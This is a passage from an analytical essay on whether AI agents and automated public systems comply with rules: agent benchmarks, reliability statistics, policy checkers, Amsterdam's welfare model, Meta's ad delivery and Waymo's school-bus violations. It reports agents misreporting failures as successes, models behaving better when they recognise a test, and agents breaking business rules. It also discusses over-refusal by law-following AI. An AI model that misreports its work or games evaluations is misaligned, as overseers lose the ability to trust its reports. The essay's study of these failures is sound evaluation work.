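The test in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an agency's work. A language model plays a customer service agent for an online shop or an airline, with the company's policy in its system prompt. A second model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes the company's database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct one.

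Marking is fast and exact because it checks only whether the right changes result, whatever course the conversation takes. The designers rewrote each script until the policy allowed only one outcome. But the marking misses some violations. For example, an agent that sends back a customer's lamp without first asking for confirmation breaks the policy but may still get full marks.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61 per cent of the shop's tasks and 35 per cent of the airline's. Yao and colleagues then deleted the policy from the system prompt and reran the test. At the shop, GPT-4o's success rate fell by only about four percentage points, so it had probably relied on common sense for most of the tasks it completed. At the airline, where the baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin, the rate fell from 33 to 11 per cent.

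Any agency could repeat this experiment cheaply. If a model decides claims almost as well without the guidance, its high score is poor evidence that it follows the guidance, and it may decide claims wrongly where the statute differs from what most people would expect.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the airline tasks, keeps only 26 of the original 50. Some of the others were ambiguous or impossible, and some had keys that contradicted the policy. For instance, an agent could fail a task because it obeyed the policy and refused to cancel a flight. The designers deliberately kept this policy simple, so anyone who marks a model's decisions under a real statute is likely to make similar mistakes.

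On the 26 remaining tasks, the most accurate agent succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a compliance score of 0.98 out of 1 for this agent, where a lower score means more frequent violations of constraints such as the airline's policy. Most of its failures therefore seem to be cases where the agent breaks no rule that the score covers but doesn't do everything it should for the customer. A benefits agency can't treat such failures as harmless, because it breaks the law if it doesn't pay an eligible parent.

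### Results in 2026

Companies rarely keep their whole policy on one page. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that works for a bank and has to search 698 documents for the rules. A task requires about 19 of these documents on average. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but given the card's recent transactions, the bank's policies require the agent to cancel it instead.

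The best model completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4 per cent on all four attempts. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still below 40 per cent when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed. Newer models do better, and the top score on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a version of the test by the independent company Artificial Analysis, is now 51.3 per cent.

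AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests AI agents on office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which the agent must record a sale to Meridian Corp and notify the right team. The customer database has three companies with nearly the same name, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates, and the policy on whom to notify is in an old email that the agent has to find. A program checks that the right teams got the right message and no other team got one.

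Artificial Analysis runs 657 such tasks and separates objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which it must not break. A single broken guardrail reduces the score for the whole task to zero. In July 2026, the best model scored 48.6 per cent, and every model broke business rules, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led with 79.3 per cent on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. The same model achieves 94 per cent of the objectives if violations don't count. If it breaks rules about equally often in tasks it does well and tasks it does badly, then

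1 − 79.3/94 ≈ 16 per cent,

which means that it breaks a rule in about one task in six.

A few small, old models average zero violations, presumably because they complete very few tasks, so a violation rate means little without a completion rate.

The score also includes credit for partly finished work. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent but fully completed only 41.6 per cent of tasks without a violation. Zapier counts only complete successes, and its best results currently range from 43 per cent in human resources to 68 per cent in marketing and operations. The designers put traps in these tasks, so an agency with tidy records could expect better results.

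Zapier also found that models often report success when they have failed. In one analysis, Anthropic's Opus model did this in 72 per cent of its failures and Google's Gemini in 91 per cent. If a model notes in the file that it has checked whose money is in the account, a reviewer should want evidence other than the note. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use, which makes all these scores weaker evidence of compliance.

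### Why one success is not enough

Suppose a model decides 95 per cent of claims correctly. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets eight different claims right is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66 per cent.

A success rate that sounds excellent for one claim still leaves a one in three chance of at least one mistake across eight claims.

Researchers also repeat the same task, to learn whether a success was luck. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in k attempts out of k. If it succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, they estimate this chance as

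C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and then average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five attempts out of six scores 83 per cent for a single attempt. For four in a row, it scores C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33 per cent.

GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25 per cent on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸). The model must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

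Two models that each decide 95 per cent of claims correctly on average can treat claimants very differently. One errs at random, with a 5 per cent chance of error on every claim, so it decides the same claim correctly eight times in a row only 66 per cent of the time. The other always gets the same 5 per cent of claims wrong and the rest right, so it decides 95 per cent of claims correctly all eight times. Each will make about 50,000 wrong decisions in a million. The first model violates procedural regularity because it treats identical claimants differently. The second treats them alike, but running a claim again won't correct its mistakes.

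Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a mixture of both patterns in current models. Their test measures reliability, not adherence to a policy. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each (16 correct answers) averaged 86 per cent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the corresponding figures were 91 and 63 per cent.

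Across the 18 models in the test, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. An agency could reduce the second kind of error by running each claim three times and taking the majority decision. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time on some type of claim, the majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90 per cent

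of the time. But where the model is right only 10 per cent of the time, voting lowers this to about 3 per cent.

The agency could also fix the model's random numbers, as Kroll and colleagues recommend for lotteries, so that identical claims always get identical answers. But Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the model might still pay one parent and refuse another because they described the same facts in a different order. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with just one and got the other three right every time.

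The percentages don't carry over to benefit claims, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People weren't perfect either, and got the original question in each family right 91 per cent of the time. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, however, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail. That kind of mistake would be a worry in any agency, because a model might similarly apply the savings rule that most countries have and miss an unusual exception in the local statute.

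### Putting rules around the model

Designers can keep the language model but put exact rules around it. In τ-bench, the shop's software won't exchange an order that hasn't arrived yet, whatever the agent tries. An engineer could prove that this restriction holds, as with any other written rule. But the airline's software doesn't check the baggage allowance, so passengers depend on the agent to apply it correctly.

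If the database is correct, a coded check catches every violation of the rule it enforces, but it catches nothing else. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures at the shop. In 55 per cent of them, the agent gave the customer wrong information or got a detail wrong, for example by choosing the wrong lamp. The policy allows an exchange for either lamp, so a check on exchanges would not have caught that mistake. In 19 per cent of the failures, the agent dealt with only part of the request.

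The agent misunderstood the policy in the remaining 25 per cent of these failures, which is a rough upper limit on the share that coded rules could have caught. A checker would have missed even some of those. One customer wanted to exchange two items from an order, but the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged the first item by itself, so the customer could no longer exchange the second. A rule enforcing the limit would have blocked a second exchange but allowed the first, which was the mistake.

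A more ambitious checker would put the policy into logic and test each of the model's decisions against it. For the savings statute, the condition might be

refuse → (balance − money held for a child) > €10,000.

A computer can check this condition perfectly once it has both numbers. But suppose the mother wrote in her claim that "some of it is really my daughter's". Something has to turn this sentence into a number, probably a language model. If the model enters €3,000, the checker blocks the refusal. If it enters zero because the mother didn't give an amount, the checker approves the refusal, since 11,200 − 0 is more than 10,000. People can also misread the statute when they write the condition, as the students and lawyers did in the coding experiments, but the agency can correct that mistake once for everybody. A mistake in translating the facts can happen again with every new claim.

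Some researchers therefore use a second language model as the checker. In *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), this model reads the whole conversation, compares it with the policy and explains to the agent how to correct a mistake. With this help, the share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. PolicyGuard also caught more violations than checks on the details of a single action, and blocked fewer actions. This is plausible, because checking the action alone can't show whether the agent followed a rule such as "ask the customer to confirm first".

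The same researchers got a larger improvement by giving the policy more structure. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns each policy into a graph of steps. A checking model tracks the customer's place in the graph and gives the agent its next step. Across an airline, a shop and a telephone company, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 per cent. At the telephone company, whose procedures most resemble a flowchart, it rose from 19 to 61 per cent.

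In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) also found that structure can matter more than the choice of model. They compared agents with a fixed prompt and agents whose prompt changed under explicit control of the policy's steps, using 703 customer support conversations. With the changing prompt, the small model GPT-4o-mini followed the policy better than the more capable GPT-4o.

The gains are large enough that an agency using a language model should probably build something of this kind. But even with PolicyGuide, GPT-5.4 failed at least once in four attempts on 38 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models released since would presumably fail less often. When the checker is itself a language model, however, its approval is another statistical judgement and does not guarantee compliance.

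### Models that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. In their view, earlier scholars assumed that engineers would have to translate a few legal rules into code, whereas language models can already read laws and reason about them.

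This is a fair reply to part of Hart's argument. A language model can consider whether a father with a sick child has made "reasonable efforts" to find work, which no two-line rule can do. But even a very good reader can't settle the cases that Hart thought a rule's words leave open.

The proposal works best for orders that are plainly illegal. If a manager told the model to delete appeals before the tribunal saw them, a refusal would protect claimants, and the model wouldn't risk losing a job as an employee would. The proposal would do much less for the mother with €11,200. The agency honestly believes that the statute counts her daughter's money, so the model would have to override the agency's interpretation on a point that no court has decided.

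False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is illegal, and the model refuses all of these but also refuses 1 per cent of lawful instructions. In a million instructions, it would correctly refuse 100 and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Staff who saw a hundred mistaken refusals for every justified one would soon look for a way to switch the refusals off. The model could instead send doubtful instructions to a lawyer, but that would require enough lawyers to read about 10,000 of them.

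Tests of company policies give only indirect evidence about law-following. Guo and Wolfe's prompts cover OpenAI's hard rules, but only in short conversations, and τ-bench's designers removed the ambiguity that makes law difficult. *DRIP-R* (2026) is a closer model for a legal test. Its agents handle returns for a shop whose written policy is ambiguous. They don't know in advance where the ambiguity lies, and they are instructed to collect all the relevant facts before deciding. GPT-5.4 then marks the results. A test for a benefits agency could work the same way, but experienced lawyers would have to mark it and would need a way to record that some claims have two defensible answers.

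## Measurements of systems in use

A test marked by lawyers would show how an agency's model handles the claims chosen for the test. Real claimants have stranger circumstances, and staff and old databases also affect what happens to them. In three cases, people have measured what a system did in use and compared the results with a value its designers had tried to build in. Amsterdam wanted a welfare model that treated groups equally. Meta had to show housing advertisements to a fair mix of people. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had to make its cars stop for school buses.

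### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, city staff look for mistakes in the application and pass doubtful cases to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. The city developed a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its own caseworkers.

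Few public bodies have tried harder than the city to build policy values into an automated decision system. *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that, over several years, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, audited the model extensively for bias and asked welfare recipients to comment on the design. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the resulting system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in 2025.

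Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, according to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods. None was gender, ethnic background or any other characteristic that discrimination law protects. The designers knew that permitted facts could still act as proxies for these characteristics. They chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

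They also had to decide what fairness meant. The figures for the city's first model show how much depended on this.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

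The city decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation does harm and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. By this measure, the first model was 29 per cent worse for non-Dutch applicants. When wrongly flagged people were counted as a share of those who needed no investigation, the model was 70 per cent worse for non-Dutch applicants. Someone who looked only at the flagged applicants would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch.

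Even if the city had met its target exactly, innocent Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would not have faced equal risks. The table implies that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants (13.7/25.9) and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch (17.7/43.9) needed no investigation. If 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group had been wrongly flagged, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34 per cent chance of being investigated, compared with 26 per cent for an innocent Dutch one. "Innocent" here means only that an official saw no reason to investigate, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

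The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seem to have wrongly investigated foreign nationals less often than Dutch ones.

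To correct the model, the city changed how much each old case counted in training. Suppose the files contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom caseworkers thought worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom they thought worth investigating. The designer can count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both come to 50. The remaining applicants get the opposite treatment:

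Western, not worth investigating: 60 × 0.83 ≈ 50  
Non-Western, not worth investigating: 40 × 1.25 = 50.

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts who deserves an investigation, so the model is less likely to learn proxies for it.

The city adjusted the weights only for nationality. On the old applications, this made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the difference between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong grew, as expected from the impossibility results. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too.

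Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam said in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said that the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, the opposite of the bias seen before the correction for nationality. The city investigated more people than before, but its investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

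The makeup of the training data can explain the increase in investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of the people they screened. A hypothetical model that flags 70 per cent of the cases worth investigating and 30 per cent of the rest would flag 350 of 1,000 applicants correctly and 150 wrongly if half deserved investigation. If only 7 per cent did, it would flag 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold for flagging could have corrected for this.

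The reversed bias is harder to explain. If the groups who applied in 2023 differed less than those in the old files, weights chosen for the old difference would overcorrect, but this is a guess that can't be tested with the totals the city released. Chance may also have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, the city would have needed about 1,600 applicants of each sex for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level.

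In the pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the old screening, so nobody could compare the system with what caseworkers would have done with the same applications. The city could have avoided this weakness by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

Smart Check failed to guarantee fairness, but Amsterdam showed reasonably good accountability by measuring its own system and stopping when the results were unsatisfactory. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

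### Meta's housing advertisements

The US Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act in how it let advertisers target housing ads and how its software delivered them. Meta denied this but settled in June 2022. The penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build new software, which it called the Variance Reduction System.

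An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software picks who sees it. The two audiences can differ without anyone intending it, as with the science job advertisement that reached fewer women than men. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the launch of a system to reduce such differences in housing advertisements, and a plan to extend it to advertisements for jobs and credit. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience and adjusts later delivery to make the two audiences more similar.

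In the settlement, "variance" means the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the actual audience to match the eligible one. If women are 55 per cent of the eligible audience and 62 per cent of the actual one, the variance for sex is seven percentage points. The Justice Department and Meta then agreed what proportion of advertisements had to have a variance within five points and what proportion within ten, and a court adopted the targets as an order. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as independent reviewer, gives the results for the first four months. The table covers advertisements with at least 300 views.

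| Share of advertisements | Target, April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target from December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10 points | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, within 5 points | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10 points | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, within 5 points | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta met every target, but in the same months the racial mix of viewers was more than five points off for nearly half of these advertisements and more than ten points off for about a quarter. Even the final targets allowed one advertisement in five to be more than ten points off. The order required only a certain share of advertisements to fall within each limit, so Meta could comply while some of its advertisements reached a very unrepresentative audience.

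Chance makes some misses unavoidable. If 300 views went at random to an audience that was half women, the women's share of views would be off by more than five percentage points for about 8 per cent of advertisements, and by more than ten points for fewer than one in a thousand. In practice, for sex, about one advertisement in eight missed by more than ten points.

The percentages for race depend on some judgement calls. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it from their surnames and postcodes. It counts someone as a member of a group if the estimated probability is more than 50 per cent. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse simulated data on about 10,000 people and calculated the results in several ways.

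| Method, applied to the same invented views | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% cut-off, no noise | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% cut-off, with Meta's noise (average of 30 runs) | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% cut-off, no noise | 12.9% | 59.5% |

None of these changes affects who saw an advertisement. Guidehouse found that analysts commonly use cut-offs of 50 to 60 per cent and considered Meta's choice reasonable. Meta showed that its noise tends to make its results look worse. The report contains no sign that Meta picked the method in order to pass. Real data might also be less sensitive to these changes than invented data. Still, the figure of 75.6 per cent of advertisements within ten points means little unless the method is given with it.

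The result also depends on the starting point for the comparison. Guidehouse explains that each eligible person is weighted by the number of housing advertisements they saw in the previous 30 days. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible, but the women saw half as many housing advertisements as the men in that period, women make up only a third of the weighted audience. An advertisement with two male views for every female view would then have a variance of zero.

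Because variance compares shares, it also leaves out side effects that would matter to people looking for a home. Suppose an advertisement gets 620 views from women and 380 from men, and the audience should be half and half. The software could balance it by adding 240 views among men or by removing 240 among women. Either change brings the variance to zero, but men gain nothing from the second.

Timing could be a problem too. If women have 620 of the first 1,000 views, they must have only 380 of the next 1,000 to restore the balance, and somebody may have rented the flat by then. A reviewer could look for such effects by checking how many people each advertisement reached, what it cost the advertiser and when each group saw it, but the agreed targets cover none of these.

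Meta reported in December 2023 that it had also passed the second review. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight and regular reviews would continue until 27 June 2026, when the settlement was due to end. On those terms, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or file a compliance report every four months, but the Fair Housing Act still applies.

### Waymo and school buses

The duty to stop for a school bus seems an ideal case for compliance by design. Texas law requires a driver to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to wait. There is little to interpret, and a programmer could write the rule in one line:

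```
if a stopped school bus has active signals: stay stopped
```

In September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody inside drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the failure. Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses, but also not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two aims caused no known conflict of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on when they should have kept waiting.

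Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and passed a bus. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter that lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) sent to Waymo on 20 November, lists 19 violations that the district had counted since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five of them, including one in which a student was still in the road, came after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the new software until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have had it.

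The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school travel times until it "can guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Waymo declined. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations are about 0.3 per cent of that number, but judging who drives better also requires knowing Waymo's share of all encounters with stopped buses. If that share were 1 per cent, its cars would have broken the law less than a third as often as other drivers, but if it were 0.1 per cent,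 they would have broken it nearly three times as often.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A short test can miss a rare failure. If a car breaks the rule once in 500 encounters, a test with 100 encounters will show no violation 82 per cent of the time.

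By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than its November total. Excluding holidays, that was roughly five weeks of school. The old rate would have produced seven or eight violations in that time, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The numbers were too small to show that the fix had helped, but they did show that it had not solved the problem.

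One of the January violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

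An engineer could have proved that the car never moves while its software registers a bus with active signals, and the proof would have held that morning. The error came from a person who was part of the overall system but outside the program. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote assistants.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story. The rate of incidents may still have fallen. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 33 school weeks since, for example, most would have come after the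 fix, but the weekly rate would have dropped from 2.2 to 0.9. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA treats the totals as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Albiston and colleagues appear to have wrongly attributed a crash to Waymo. They describe a self-driving car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which fits an October 2023 crash in San Francisco involving Cruise, a rival company.

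### What auditors can see

Outsiders can check much of a system's compliance if they can observe its decisions themselves. Austin ISD had cameras on all 519 of its buses, and within about two weeks it could contradict Waymo's assurance that updates had resolved the problem, without access to the software or permission from the company. A lack of recorded violations is much weaker evidence of compliance. Los Angeles told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, but this is reassuring only if the district had a good way of recording them.

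The bus camera footage could not show why the cars drove on. A car that wrongly calculates that it is in the way looks much like a car whose remote assistant has given it the wrong answer, but the first problem requires new code and the second requires better training or supervision of the assistants. The explanations came from Waymo's recall report and from an NTSB investigation to which Waymo is a party. Regulators can also question a company directly, as NHTSA did in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Access to a company's internal data can also supply the number of lawful stops, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

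Outsiders have even less evidence about welfare models. No camera records a wrongful investigation, and an applicant cannot know whether the city would have treated someone else differently. Lighthouse Reports had spent over a year fighting for similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied with its request at once. European data protection law still prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groupings.

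Other audits could copy this arrangement, but it requires trusting the city, which could have sent false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal documents. A more practical problem is that the city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the corrected model also differed slightly from those in its published bias report. Keeping records from the start would have helped. The cryptographic methods that Kroll and colleagues describe might also help, because a city that had committed to its data in advance could prove that the totals came from those data without releasing anyone's file.

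Guidehouse had a more official role than the journalists but a narrower task. Meta proposed the firm, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse received totals for each advertisement and recalculated Meta's percentages. Its results matched Meta's to the last decimal place, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. Guidehouse had no data on individual users in the reporting period, so it could not check whether Meta's totals matched what people had seen, or how often the estimates of race were wrong. It tested those parts of the calculation on invented people instead.

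Guidehouse's task was to verify the agreed metrics. No one asked it whether Meta's advertisements complied with the Fair Housing Act. A reader who takes "verified compliance" to mean compliance with the Act is making the mistake that sociologists call symbolic compliance, in which a sign of compliance replaces the duty itself.

An audit with both kinds of access would be stronger than any of these. For a benefits agency, an outside body could draw a random sample of paid and refused claims, interview the claimants, and compare their answers with the agency's logs. The auditors might learn from the interviews that some of a mother's €11,200 belonged to her daughter, a fact no log would contain. The logs would show whether the program, the data or a caseworker had caused the refusal. The sample would have to include parents who were paid, because the auditors also need to know how many decisions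 were correct.

### How much a clean record is worth

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations around school buses since March 2026. If so, the cars have probably become much safer. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between March and early November, and having none would have been practically impossible.

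The record still does not rule out violations. If violations occur independently, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/20, or 0.15, a week, which is about five in a 36-week school year. Waymo would need about three school years without a violation to lower the limit to one a year. Citations also undercount violations, because a car that passes a bus without being filmed gets no ticket.

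The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, which is a large assumption for software that a company updates regularly. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. The software release that made them drive past school buses is dated August 2025. The earlier miles were good evidence about the earlier software, but they could not reveal a fault that Waymo had not yet introduced. After each update, an auditor has to establish which parts of the old record still apply. The same applies when a benefits agency retrains its model, changes its database or gives its caseworkers a new manual.

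## Inquiries and court cases on benefit systems that broke the law

Most of what outsiders know about unlawful benefit systems comes from lawsuits, audits and official inquiries. Three well-documented systems, in Colorado, Michigan and Australia, relied mainly on written rules. Engineers can verify such rules, so the uncertainties of machine learning can't explain what went wrong.

Royal commissions are appointed to examine benefit systems that have gone wrong, so inquiries can show how systems come to break the law, but not how often. They may also miss many errors. The American law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), calls Colorado's system a "worst-case scenario", but adds that errors with less dramatic results are more likely to stay hidden.

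### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In 2004, Colorado began using a new computer system to decide who should get food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. State programmers turned the eligibility rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them. Caseworkers reviewed the results and issued the final decisions.

By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the tables. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that no federal or state law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, although Colorado law disqualifies people with drug convictions only if the court found they had misused food stamps. Some errors favoured claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students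 who didn't work the required 20 hours a week.

Citron identifies the wrong rules from the notes the state wrote when it corrected them, so the total leaves out any that nobody noticed. The system made as many as 11,000 errors a month, and hundreds of thousands overall. State auditors checked a sample of cases and found at least one error in 72 per cent of the food stamp applications and 41 per cent of the Medicaid cases.

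Citron attributes such rules largely to programmers who did not know the policies well. Deloitte consultants who reviewed the Colorado system in 2005 also partly blamed programmers' misreadings. Food stamp law, for example, is easy to miscode. Unemployed adults without children can get food stamps for only three months, but there are six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still more. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also be responsible. Caseworkers develop their own ways of applying ambiguous policies, and a new system may turn these habits into code without legislators or the public ever having discussed them.

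Most of this is a failure of interpretation. The question that asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars is a clear example, because someone had to invent it. The cancer rule is harder to classify, because Citron thinks the programmers may have understood the law and made a coding mistake, which would be a failure of implementation. She asked the state for the programmers' notes but received only the lists of corrections. If the programmers had written down what each table was supposed to do before they coded it, an investigator could have compared that document with the statute and then with the code. A proof that the code matched the document would have caught coding mistakes but not misreadings of the law.

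Testing could have caught both, but Colorado tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it across the state. The USDA Office of Inspector General, which audits the federal food stamp programme, cites a press report that the state went ahead against the advice of systems experts and county officials.

Corrections were slow even after problems became public. The *Denver Post* reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not fix the rule until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers learned to enter false information to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults. These workarounds helped claimants, but the false entries made the system's records unreliable as evidence, because even a perfect log of such a case would record that the program had correctly applied its rules to facts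 a caseworker had made up.

Colorado still uses the system, and its letters to claimants have been a problem for almost twenty years. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months of 2005. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medicaid Correspondence* (2023) reports at least one problem in 72 of the 80 letters auditors examined, including contradictory messages and missing information. Consultants had pointed out many of the same faults in 2016 and 2020. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Colorado Seizes the Moment to Rebuild a People-Centered Benefits System* (2026), a caseworker might have to go through 80 screens to process one moderately complex application.

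Other states besides Colorado had similar errors. A class action in California alleged that the state's system had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people for missing an annual review that no law required. In Texas, auditors gave the state's system six test cases on food stamps, and it got four wrong. Those four failures show that the system was not ready for use, though six cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

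### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. One of its tasks was to find people who had lied to get unemployment benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in a lawsuit by people whom it had accused:

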